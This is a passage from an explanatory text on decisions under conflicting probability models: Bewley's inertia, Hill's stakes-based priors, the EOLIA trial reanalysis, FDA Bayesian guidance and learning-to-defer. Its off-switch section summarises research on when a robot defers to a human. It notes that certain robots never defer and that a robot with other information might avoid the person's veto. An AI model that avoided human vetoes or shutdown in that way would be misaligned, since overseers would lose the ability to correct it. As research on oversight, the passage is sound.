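In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), the economist Truman Bewley built a theory of choice around this requirement. He had circulated the theory since 1986. It keeps most of the standard axioms but drops completeness, so a person prefers one option to another only when it is better under every prior. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, so Bewley adds an assumption, which he calls *inertia*, that a person keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

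At the start, no option beats another under both models, so the planner keeps whatever is already there. If the planner then gets the evidence that favours floods by 2 to 1, flood defence beats the mixed scheme under both models, but which of the two defences is better still depends on the model.

| Default | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed scheme | Keep it | Build flood defence |
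| Drought defence | Keep it | Keep it |
| Flood defence | Keep it | Keep it |

A planner who starts with the mixed scheme can therefore leave it before the models agree about which defence is better. The mixed scheme is easier to leave because wrongly leaving it loses only 38, while wrongly keeping it loses 62. The planner can leave once the evidence favours floods by a ratio above about 1.4, or drought by a ratio above about 2.5.

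The table also shows why people object to the rule. Three planners with the same evidence and payoffs can choose differently because they start with different defaults, and critics say the default is arbitrary.

Bewley argues that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. A person could just as rationally move to an option that is neither better nor worse than the status quo. But without some assumption like inertia, he argues, choices among unranked options would be arbitrary. Inertia also prevents one kind of exploitation. Each change must be an improvement under every prior, so a series of changes cannot lead the planner back to an earlier option with less money.

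The theory also needs a definition of the status quo. In one version, it is the plan a person had before a new option appeared that they had given no chance of appearing. If the region had planned to keep the mixed scheme, and an unforeseen technique then made flood defence possible, the mixed scheme would be the default. In another version, people cannot plan for everything, so they make rough plans and abandon them only when they judge that an improvement requires it. Both versions give the planner a way to identify the default, but neither helps much if the region has never had a plan for its water.

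People often disagree without betting, and Bewley thinks inertia explains this where the standard theory does not. If one person puts the probability of floods at 0.3 and another at 0.8, and both maximise expected value, they should be happy to bet with each other. At a price of 55 for a contract that pays 100 if there are floods, each expects to gain 25. Under Bewley's rule, two people bet only if the lowest probability one considers reasonable is above the highest the other does. Someone with a range from 0.5 to 0.8 would pay less than 50 for the contract, and someone with a range from 0.3 to 0.6 would want more than 60 to sell it, so they would not trade. The lack of betting is suggestive evidence for inertia, but people may also avoid bets because they suspect that the other side knows something. Bewley doubts this explanation, since people usually seem fond of their own judgements, but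 he accepts that only careful empirical work could establish how well his theory predicts behaviour.

Bewley's rule uses the worst case of the change, not the worst case of each option as the easily confused worst-case rule does. Suppose the default is flood defence, worth 80 under the 0.8 model and 30 under the other. The worst-case rule would replace it with the mixed scheme, whose worst case is 38. Bewley's rule would keep it, because the change loses 42 points if the 0.8 model is right.

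### Hill's rule

Bewley's rule uses the same set of priors for a village ditch as for the defences of a whole region. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that decision-makers should consider a larger set of priors when the stakes are higher.

He describes a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Weather experts disagree somewhat, but the governor is willing to rely on an estimate that the fumes have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the fields. The factory plan falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen has the same chance of reaching the fields, but the possible benefits and harms are a thousand times larger, so the governor is no longer comfortable relying on the estimate.

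Hill turns this into a bet on an urn with a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are.

| Bet | If blue | If red | Lowest expected value with at most 10 red | Lowest expected value with at most 10,000 red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Win $10,000 | Lose $1 million | $9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large | Win $10 million | Lose $1 billion | $9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

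The governor might reasonably rely on the advisers when he takes the small bet, but refuse the large one because there he relies only on what he knows for certain. No fixed set of priors allows this under the worst-case rule. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand also multiplies the lowest expected value by a thousand, so it cannot change from a gain to a loss. The cost-based threshold also leaves out this kind of caution.

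Hill's rule starts from several sets of priors, one inside another. A planner is more confident in a claim about probabilities if it is true throughout a larger set. For example, the probability of floods rather than drought might run from 0.52 to 0.65 in the planner's smaller set and from 0.3 to 0.8 in the larger one. The claim that floods are more likely than drought is then true throughout the smaller set but not the larger one, so the planner believes it with only limited confidence. The rule assigns a set to each level of stakes, and the planner applies some decision rule to the set that matches the stakes of the decision.

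Under the worst-case rule, the lowest expected values are as follows.

| Option | Low stakes, 0.52 to 0.65 | High stakes, 0.3 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Flood defence | 52 | 30 |
| Drought defence | 35 | 20 |
| Mixed scheme | 38 | 38 |

The planner builds flood defence if the stakes are low and the mixed scheme if they are high. The payoffs have the same proportions in both cases, but one unit might be worth a thousand euros to a single village and a million to a region. For intermediate stakes, the planner does not need to know the exact set of probabilities, because flood defence remains the best choice as long as the set contains no probability below 0.38.

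The same sets can be used with other rules. Under Bewley's rule, a planner facing low stakes would switch from either of the other options to flood defence, because flood defence beats both throughout the range from 0.52 to 0.65. With high stakes, the planner would keep the default.

Hill defends the idea as a matter of using appropriate tools. Insisting on near-certainty before a trivial decision is pedantic, and relying on a hunch when many lives are at stake is irresponsible if it can be avoided. He also argues that the rule divides the work sensibly. Scientists can report which claims hold throughout which sets, and policymakers can decide how much confidence a decision needs. Rudner's value judgement is still needed, but policymakers make it instead of scientists.

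Someone still has to choose how quickly the set of priors should grow with the stakes, and climate data cannot settle that. Hill treats this choice as a reflection of the decision-maker's attitude to caution, just as payoffs reflect the decision-maker's values. His method requires less than weighting each prior, because the planner only has to order them, from those that belong in every set to those that matter only when the stakes are high. Ordinary statistics can sometimes help to supply this order. Hill suggests using a 90% confidence interval when little is at stake and a 99% interval when a lot is.

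A more serious difficulty is that large decisions can consist of small ones. A thousand copies of the governor's small bet, all on the same ball, equal the large bet. If he judges each copy separately, he will accept all of them and end up with the large bet, which he would have refused. A region could do the same by approving its flood defences one village at a time. The natural remedy is to count what the region has already committed when judging the stakes of the next decision. This seems right, but it means the planner cannot judge a project's stakes from that project alone.

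### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors in medicine

Hill also describes two patients who each have a 2/3 probability of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all agree, while the other's conflict. He suggests that a doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient. In situations like this, medical statisticians can repeat an analysis with priors that represent different starting opinions.

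A *sceptical prior* gives a large benefit from the new treatment a low probability, and an *enthusiastic prior* assumes that the treatment probably works. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains how researchers can use these priors to decide whether to stop a trial early. If the treatment appears to work, they stop only if the results are good enough even with a sceptical prior. If it appears not to work, they stop only if the results are bad enough even with an enthusiastic prior. Otherwise they continue the trial, which is the default. The two conditions serve the same purpose as the ratios of 7/3 and 4 in the flood-or-drought example.

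The EOLIA trial shows how much the choice of prior can matter. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on 249 patients with very severe lung failure. Within 60 days, 35% of the patients who received ECMO early had died, compared with 46% of those who received conventional ventilation with ECMO available as a rescue. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and doctors disagreed about what to conclude.

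Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, reanalysed the EOLIA trial under several priors. To make the priors easier to understand, they described each one as if it came from an earlier trial. The last three columns give the probabilities, after EOLIA, that early ECMO reduces the death rate at all, by at least 2 percentage points, and by at least 10 percentage points.

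| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | Any reduction | At least 2 points | At least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | Essentially none | 96% | 92% | 53% |
| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, risk of death a third lower | 99% | 98% | 65% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, risk of death 22% lower | 99% | 97% | 51% |
| Sceptical | 100 patients, no difference | 93% | 86% | 30% |
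| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, no difference | 88% | 78% | 13% |
| From earlier studies | Three real studies at full weight | 99% | 98% | 79% |

Whether the priors agree depends on the question and the threshold. Early ECMO meets an 85% threshold for the probability of any reduction in deaths under every prior, but it misses a 95% threshold under both sceptical priors. The priors disagree much more about a reduction of at least 10 points, which has a probability of 13% under one prior and 79% under another. A doctor who would use early ECMO for even a small benefit can therefore largely ignore the conflict, but it matters to a doctor who thinks only a large benefit would justify the costs and risks.

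Goligher and colleagues also justify their limit on scepticism. Their strongly sceptical prior is equivalent to a trial slightly larger than EOLIA that found no difference. No published trial of early ECMO in its current form is that large, so they argue that stronger scepticism would be unreasonable. The theoretical literature on sets of priors mostly lacks arguments of this kind. The argument does not settle whether the strongly sceptical prior is itself reasonable, but early ECMO would miss a 95% threshold even without that prior, because it reaches only 93% under the milder sceptical one.

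A health technology assessment, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, objects that the reanalysis was unplanned and that its priors were very flexible, which could have biased the results. Goligher and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the priors after the trial's results appeared, too late to ask doctors what they had believed beforehand. The objection would be more serious if they had reported only one favourable prior. Readers worried about bias can look at the strongly sceptical row, which is the least favourable to ECMO. But no choice of prior can correct problems with the trial itself. It stopped early, and many patients in the comparison group received ECMO.

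### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, published draft guidance on these methods for public comment. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is not binding, but it gives companies a good idea of what the regulator would want to see. A company should decide before the trial what will count as success, usually in the form

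Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required. The draft describes three ways to choose these numbers.

A company can choose c to limit how often a trial would succeed if the drug did not work, typically to 2.5%. If the prior adds almost no information, c is then roughly 0.975, and EOLIA's 96% would narrowly miss. If the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial, the company and the regulator can instead interpret the probability directly and ask, at c = 0.98 for example, whether a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. Or they can set c by comparing the harm from approving an ineffective drug with the harm from rejecting an effective one. If the first were 19 times as bad as the second, c would be 0.95. This is the cost-based threshold again, and it comes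 closest to what Rudner had in mind.

The FDA's draft guidance suggests that sceptical priors could be appropriate when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be more than a small improvement on existing ones. It notes that they have not been standard practice in drug development. Most of its advice concerns the risk that a company will start with a prior that is too favourable. Suppose a drug works in adults and the company tests it in children. If the adult results count in full, they may meet the criterion before the trial in children has begun, and may outweigh that trial's results. The draft therefore recommends giving such results less weight when there is doubt about how well they apply.

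One way to do this is to mix a prior based on the adult results with one that contains almost no information. The adult results then lose influence automatically if the children respond differently. This is linear pooling with weights that change as evidence comes in, but someone still has to choose the starting weights.

The FDA also wants companies to repeat the main analysis with a range of other reasonable priors and report how the conclusions change. It does not require a drug to succeed under all of them, and it gives no rule for a drug that succeeds under some and fails under others, as early ECMO would at a 95% threshold.

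## Handing the decision to a person

When the evidence is too weak to favour one option under every prior, the planner could defer, which means letting somebody else decide. Deferral differs from abstention, which may leave the decision unmade. It only helps if the other person is likely enough to choose well to justify asking them. Most work on deferral comes from machine learning, where a program has to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human expert. The same calculation applies to a planner who can consult a reviewer.

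### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges a fixed penalty for abstaining, as if whoever took over the unanswered cases did equally well on all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that the person incurs on each case, and called the result *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a general version of the objective. With a separate cost of asking, the program tries to minimise the average, over all cases, of

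(1 − r) × machine's loss + r × (person's loss + c).

Here r is 0 if the machine answers and 1 if it hands the case to a person, so only one of the two terms counts in each case. The machine's loss is the harm done by its answer, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The person's loss is the harm done by the person's answer, on the same scale. The last term, c, is the added loss from asking, such as the expert's time, and it can vary from case to case.

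To minimise this average, the machine should hand over a case when the person's expected loss plus c is lower than its own expected loss. With losses of 0 and 1, that means handing over when

probability that the person is right − c > probability that the machine's best answer is right.

So the decision to hand over a case should depend on how accurate the person is likely to be, as well as on how unsure the machine is. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Suppose it diagnoses 60% of these correctly and the doctor only 50%, while for some other condition it diagnoses 90% correctly and the doctor 98%. If asking the doctor counts as 0.02 of an error, the program should keep the first kind of case and hand over the second. A program that handed over its least confident cases would do the reverse. Madras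 and colleagues add that if the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased program should probably hand over fewer of that group's cases.

To learn this rule, a program needs records of the expert's decision and the right answer in past cases. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "hand over" to the list of possible answers. Training raises the score for the right answer and, when the expert was right, the score for "hand over" too. The program hands over a case whenever "hand over" scores highest. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this training loss leads to the best rule if the program can learn any function.

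Mozannar and Sontag show that training the program on its own, then comparing estimates of how often it and the expert are right, can fail when the program is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the program can only separate classes with a straight line. If the program learns from all the cases, its line will probably work badly for both groups. If it instead learns what to answer and when to hand over at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the expert and find a line that works well for the smaller one.

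### A reviewer for the flood-or-drought decision

Suppose the planner can give up 5 points to have a reviewer study the region and choose between the two defences. The reviewer makes the right choice 80% of the time, whichever weather is coming. Handing over the decision then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 under either model.

| Option | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.8 |
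|---|---|---|
| Flood defence | 30 | 80 |
| Drought defence | 70 | 20 |
| Mixed scheme | 38 | 38 |
| Hand over to a reviewer who is right 80% of the time | 75 | 75 |
| Hand over to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 85 | 85 |

Whether to hand the decision to the 80% reviewer now depends on which model is right. If the 0.3 model is right, the planner's own best choice is worth 70, so handing over gains 5 points. If the 0.8 model is right, the planner's own best choice is worth 80, so handing over loses 5 points.

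Even so, the reviewer narrows the choice to handing over or flood defence, because handing over beats drought defence and the mixed scheme under both models. Handing over is also the best option under the worst-case rule, under minimax regret, and when the models are pooled with equal weights, which makes flood defence worth only 55. If the reviewer's accuracy is above 85%, handing over is worth more than 80 and is the best option under every prior from 0.3 to 0.8, so the conflict disappears.

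The likelihood ratios from the previous section explain this threshold. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to recommend drought defence if drought is coming as if floods are. A ratio of 4 moves the 0.8 model to even odds, so under that model the recommendation never makes drought defence strictly better, and the planner loses the 5-point fee without any benefit. Above 80% accuracy, the advice is useful under both models, and at 85% the benefit offsets the fee.

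The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate before floods and droughts, which an overall track record cannot establish. A reviewer who always recommends flood defence would have been right 80% of the time where floods came 80% of the time, but will be right only 30% of the time in this region if the 0.3 model is correct. Handing them the decision is equivalent to building flood defence and scoring 5 points lower. The planner therefore needs the reviewer's accuracy before floods and before droughts separately.

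The reviewer's accuracy may also be uncertain. If reasonable estimates run from 70% to 90%, handing over the decision is worth between 65 and 85. At 65 it is worth less than the planner's own best choice under both models, and at 85 it is worth more. The planner then has a range of probabilities for the reviewer as well as for the climate. This can still be progress, because a reviewer who has judged many similar projects has a record to check, while the region's future weather happens only once.

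The planner can also improve the reviewer's chances by paying for more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the objective to several experts and several sources of information, each with its own fee. The best policy chooses the pair of expert and source with the lowest expected loss plus fees. It has to choose them together because a source may correct one expert's mistakes but add little to another's judgement. Suppose a river survey costs 8 points and would raise the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 95%. Handing over with the survey is worth 95 − 5 − 8 = 82, which is more than the planner can achieve alone under either model.

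The planner doesn't have to follow the reviewer's recommendation. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may not be worth buying as they are, but they could be once the buyer subtracts the error. Similarly, a reviewer who was wrong 90% of the time in both kinds of weather would be worth 85 to a planner who did the opposite. The planner would no longer be fully deferring, since they would keep the decision and treat the recommendation as evidence.

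A program needs time to learn how to correct an expert's answers, and until then the expert looks less useful than they are. If the program judges the expert by these early results, it might stop asking and get no more answers to learn from. The method in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* therefore keeps asking while an expert might still prove worth the fee. On four sets of test data, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

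### The assistance game

The reviewer's advantage over the planner was an assumption. People have a more obvious advantage over a machine when the uncertainty is about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an *assistance game*, in which a robot and a person share the goal of doing what is best for the person, but only the person knows exactly what that is. The robot can go ahead with an act it is considering, do nothing, or propose the act and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

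Suppose the act is worth 40 if it is good for the person and −60 if it is bad, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Let q be the probability that the act is good. Reasonable priors put q anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Going ahead has an expected value of

40q − 60(1 − q) = 100q − 60.

A faultless person allows the act only when it is good, so asking them is worth 40q.

| Choice | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.8 |
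|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −30 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a faultless person | 12 | 32 |
| Ask a person who errs in 10% of cases | 6.6 | 27.6 |
| Ask a person who errs in 25% of cases | −1.5 | 21 |

The priors disagree about whether to go ahead or do nothing, but asking a faultless person beats both throughout the range, so the robot doesn't need to settle on a prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, for a single prior, asking a rational person is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the act could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

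Asking gains the value of the good acts, 40q, compared with doing nothing, and avoids the harm from the bad ones, 60(1 − q), compared with going ahead. Its benefit is the smaller of these two amounts. The benefit is 12 at both ends of the range, so asking is worthwhile under every prior as long as its drawbacks total less than 12. The benefit is greatest, at 24, when q is 0.6 and the robot's other two choices are equally good. When q is 0.5, and the robot is least sure whether the act is good, the benefit is only 20.

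People make mistakes, however. If the person errs in a fraction e of cases, whether the act is good or bad, asking is worth

40q(1 − e) − 60(1 − q)e.

With a prior of 0.3, the expected value of asking is 12 − 54e, which falls below zero when the person's error rate e is above 2/9, or about 22%. The robot should then do nothing. With a prior of 0.8, it is 32 − 44e, which falls below 20 when e is above 3/11, or about 27%, and the robot should then go ahead. Asking is therefore the best choice under every prior only if the person errs in fewer than 2/9 of cases. At an error rate of 25%, doing nothing is best under the 0.3 prior and asking is still best under the 0.8 prior, so the priors conflict again.

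At 0.3 most proposals are bad, so the main danger is that the person allows a bad one, while at 0.8 most are good and the main danger is that the person stops a good one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that a person allows an act worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 40, the person wrongly stops 27% of good acts but wrongly allows only 18% of bad ones, because a loss of 60 is easier to notice than a gain of 40. Asking is then worth about 1.1 at 0.3 and 21.2 at 0.8. It is still the best choice under both priors, although the person stops more than 2/9 of good acts.

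Their second theorem covers a robot whose belief about the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of asking is

σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of a correction.

Responsiveness is how quickly, on average, the person's chance of allowing the act rises as the act gets better. A correction occurs when the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if those corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and a toddler pressing a button is little evidence of whether the car is driving well, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

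In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to ask but less useful to the person, and the loss was larger when it had more acts to choose from. This is a reason not to make robots extremely unsure of themselves just so that they always ask. In the model, the person's response is also the robot's only source of information. If it had another source, the robot might do better to avoid the person's veto until it had learned more.

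### Mistakes and incomparable options

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) rebuilds the assistance game with a robot that learns a person's values from examples of their choices. The robot compares the status quo with a new act. A rational person always picks the option they value more, while a bounded-rational person has trouble telling similar values apart and sometimes picks the wrong one. Whether the robot should let the person decide depends on how rational the person is and how uncertain the robot is about their values.

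| | Robot is certain of the person's values | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives | Deferring is always best |
| Bounded-rational person | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if what the person knows outweighs their mistakes |

A robot that is certain has no reason to ask a person who can make mistakes, because it would learn nothing and the person might choose wrongly. This is true even if the robot is certain of the wrong thing. In 1,000 simulations where each robot learned from 30 noisy choices, robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about uncertainty, but leaves open what would happen if the robot and the person interacted repeatedly.

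Deferring is less attractive when communicating with the person carries a penalty. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking a rational person, so any penalty makes asking worse than acting. An uncertain robot should ask only if the expected improvement is at least as large as the penalty, as with the planner's 5-point fee.

Benavoli and colleagues then consider people who have several aims and no fixed way to trade one against another. Suppose a resident cares about the people in the valley and the farmers. Flood defence is worth 100 to the valley and 0 to the farmers, and drought defence is the reverse. When forced to choose, the resident puts a weight w on the valley and picks flood defence if w is above 0.5. If w is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.7 on a given day, the resident picks flood defence two-thirds of the time and drought defence the rest.

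A robot that assumes the resident has a single scale of value will mistake these reversals for errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who must choose this way looks boundedly rational to the robot. If the robot also keeps only a single estimate of the person's values, it will never defer to them. The same could happen with language models, because developers commonly train them on human choices between two answers without letting people say that neither is better.

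Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable. The robot then compares options across all of a person's scales of value, much as maximality and E-admissibility compare them across priors. They also assume that the person keeps the status quo unless the new act is better, which resembles Bewley's inertia. With these changes, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

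The theorem removes an objection to asking, but it doesn't establish that asking is best. All three options in the flood-or-drought example were undominated too, and this gave the planner no reason to choose any one of them. If the person has only the same two climate models as the planner, handing over the decision doesn't resolve the conflict. The person needs better information, or the authority to decide whose interests should count for more.

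### Robots that ask for help

A program also needs a practical test for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents one called KnowNo for robots that follow written instructions. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

KnowNo first has a language model suggest four possible next steps. It adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. These probabilities may be unreliable, so KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns such scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It works as follows for a target of 85%:

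1. Collect 400 example situations and label the right answer in each.
2. For each example, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model thought the right answer was unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st as the cut-off (85% of 401, rounded up).
4. In a new situation, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cut-off.

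If the cut-off were 0.7, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the probabilities were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it would keep both and ask. If they were 0.90 and 0.05, it would keep only the plastic bowl and go ahead with it.

The set then contains the right answer at least 85% of the time, averaged over new situations of the same kind and over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues adjust the cut-off slightly so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular examples they collected. If the person always picks the right option from the set, the robot also chooses the right plan at least 85% of the time. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the robot then keeps more options and asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two options whatever they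 were, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. They set that level so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
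|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced requests for help by 14 percentage points in both tasks, and by up to 24% in simulations. Asking for help greatly improved the robot's success rate, though it still needed help most of the time. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because the guarantee does not cover mistakes in carrying out the plan.

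The guarantee also depends on the person answering faithfully, as the person always did in these experiments. If a robot with an 85% target asked for help in 67% of cases and got wrong answers to a tenth of its questions, its success rate could fall to about 78%. Ren and colleagues suggest that future work build human error into the method.

KnowNo resembles the rules that eliminate options across a set of priors, because the robot acts alone when one option remains and asks when several do. But even when several options remain, asking can be worse than choosing alone. In the flood-or-drought example, a planner who followed this rule would consult even a reviewer who was right only 60% of the time. The handover would be worth 55, less than the planner's own best choice under either model. The planner also could not use conformal prediction to choose which options to keep, because they have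 no collection of 400 similar decisions with known answers.

### Deferral over many steps

If a robot had a separate 85% guarantee for each step of a three-step task, it might complete the whole task only 55% of the time, because each step could fail in a different 15% of cases. KnowNo avoids this by calibrating on whole tasks, so the target applies to all the steps together. For each example, it takes the lowest probability that the model gave to the right answer at any step, and it uses these probabilities to set the cut-off. With this method, the robot in the food-sorting experiment asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

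Lin and colleagues argue that when a language model carries out a long task, even perfectly accurate confidence at each step does not determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time when failures are independent, but 95% of the time when all the failures occur in the same attempts. Failures often occur together because each step builds on the model's earlier output.

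They also argue that the decision to step in should depend on whether doing so would change the result. The machine has no reason to interrupt a person over a task that is certain to fail whatever anyone does. An interruption may be worthwhile even when a task will probably succeed, if most of the remaining risk comes from one step that nobody can undo.

In the assistance game, asking before acting matters most when the act cannot be undone. Suppose the robot acts and then asks a faultless person, who can undo a bad act at a loss of 5 points. Asking first would have been better by 5(1 − q) points, which is 3.5 when q is 0.3 and 1 when q is 0.8. If nobody can undo the act, asking afterwards achieves nothing, and asking first is better by 60(1 − q) points, or 42 and 12 for the same values of q. A robot that can ask only a few questions should therefore save them for acts that cannot be undone.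 Likewise, the planner should consult the reviewer before signing a construction contract, and has less need to do so before commissioning preliminary drawings.

The most important step can be hard to recognise. Lin and colleagues describe agents' errors as early, confident and irreversible. If an agent starts with the wrong rainfall record, each later step may look reasonable even though the final design is wrong. A check just before construction may only confirm that the design fits that record, so the person also needs to look at the earlier choices.

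### Experts whose accuracy drifts

Joshi and colleagues (2023) developed a method that treats deferral as a series of linked decisions and uses reinforcement learning to learn when to hand a decision to an expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that this method deals with changes in the task but not in the expert. Most other methods also assume that an expert is equally reliable all day. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases correctly identified fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

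Suppose the reviewer handles many decisions like the planner's and is right 90% of the time when rested and 80% when tired. Handing over the decision is then worth 85 when the reviewer is rested and 75 when the reviewer is tired. If the 0.8 model is right, building flood defence without asking is worth 80, so the planner should ask only when the reviewer is rested. If the reviewer is rested for half the decisions, this averages 82.5. A planner who knows only the reviewer's average accuracy of 85% would expect 80 either way and would miss the extra 2.5 points.

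Mou and colleagues use the ordinary learning-to-defer rule but replace the expert's average accuracy with the expert's current accuracy. Their program estimates this from how accuracy usually changes over a session and from whether the expert's recent answers were right. In image classification, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators, the method raised the combined accuracy of program and expert from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest. It also did better than ordinary learning to defer on the other two tasks they tested, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech.

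The gains are probably smaller in real use, at least for X-rays, because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. But when they replayed the three image annotators' actual answers, the improvements were close to those in the simulation, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and only the 0.8-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

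Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern. When the expert followed it, withholding all feedback on their answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the program gets feedback only on the cases it hands over, so if it stops handing cases to a tired expert, it has no way to detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check for this.

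Handing over more cases can tire the expert. Mou and colleagues describe 2026 work by Zhang and colleagues that models an expert's accuracy as depending on how much the expert has already done. The decision to ask should then account for the harm to later decisions as well as the fee for this one. If a question makes the expert one percentage point less accurate on each of the next ten decisions, that adds 10 points to the 5-point fee.

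The machine's accuracy can also drift, and its confidence may not reflect this. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies systems that act when their confidence is high enough and otherwise fall back on a default or a manual review. Raising the required confidence never reduces the accuracy of the remaining decisions if and only if no band of less confident decisions is more accurate than the decisions above it. In a test on film ratings over time, confidence based on the number of past ratings broke this condition as often as random choice did. The system had plenty of data on some viewers, but their tastes had changed. A climate model fitted to a long rainfall record could be overconfident for the same reason, and a planner who consulted the reviewer only when the model's confidence was low would then ask about the wrong decisions.

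## Reporting the disagreement instead of choosing

The person who analyses the evidence often isn't the person responsible for the decision. Suppose the planner only advises a regional council. The planner could explain what follows from each climate model, add that the evidence doesn't favour either model, and let the council choose. If the planner instead averages the models and recommends flood defence, the council may never learn that a modest change in the weights would have favoured drought defence. The choice also affects whether the people in the valley or the farmers bear the risk, and a climate expert has no special authority to decide that.

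### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

Rudner argued that scientists who accept a hypothesis must judge how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, took this as a reason for scientists not to accept hypotheses at all. He thought they should report how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis and let the people who act on it judge how bad a mistake would be.

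Jeffrey's example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that the batch is safe, the physician needs 99.9%, and the vet needs 95%. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis does so at a lower probability than the physician needs, and one who rejects it deprives the monkey of a vaccine that was safe enough for it. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. But if the scientist reports the 99% probability, both can decide correctly. The difficulty is greater for scientific laws, which affect many decisions where the consequences of error differ.

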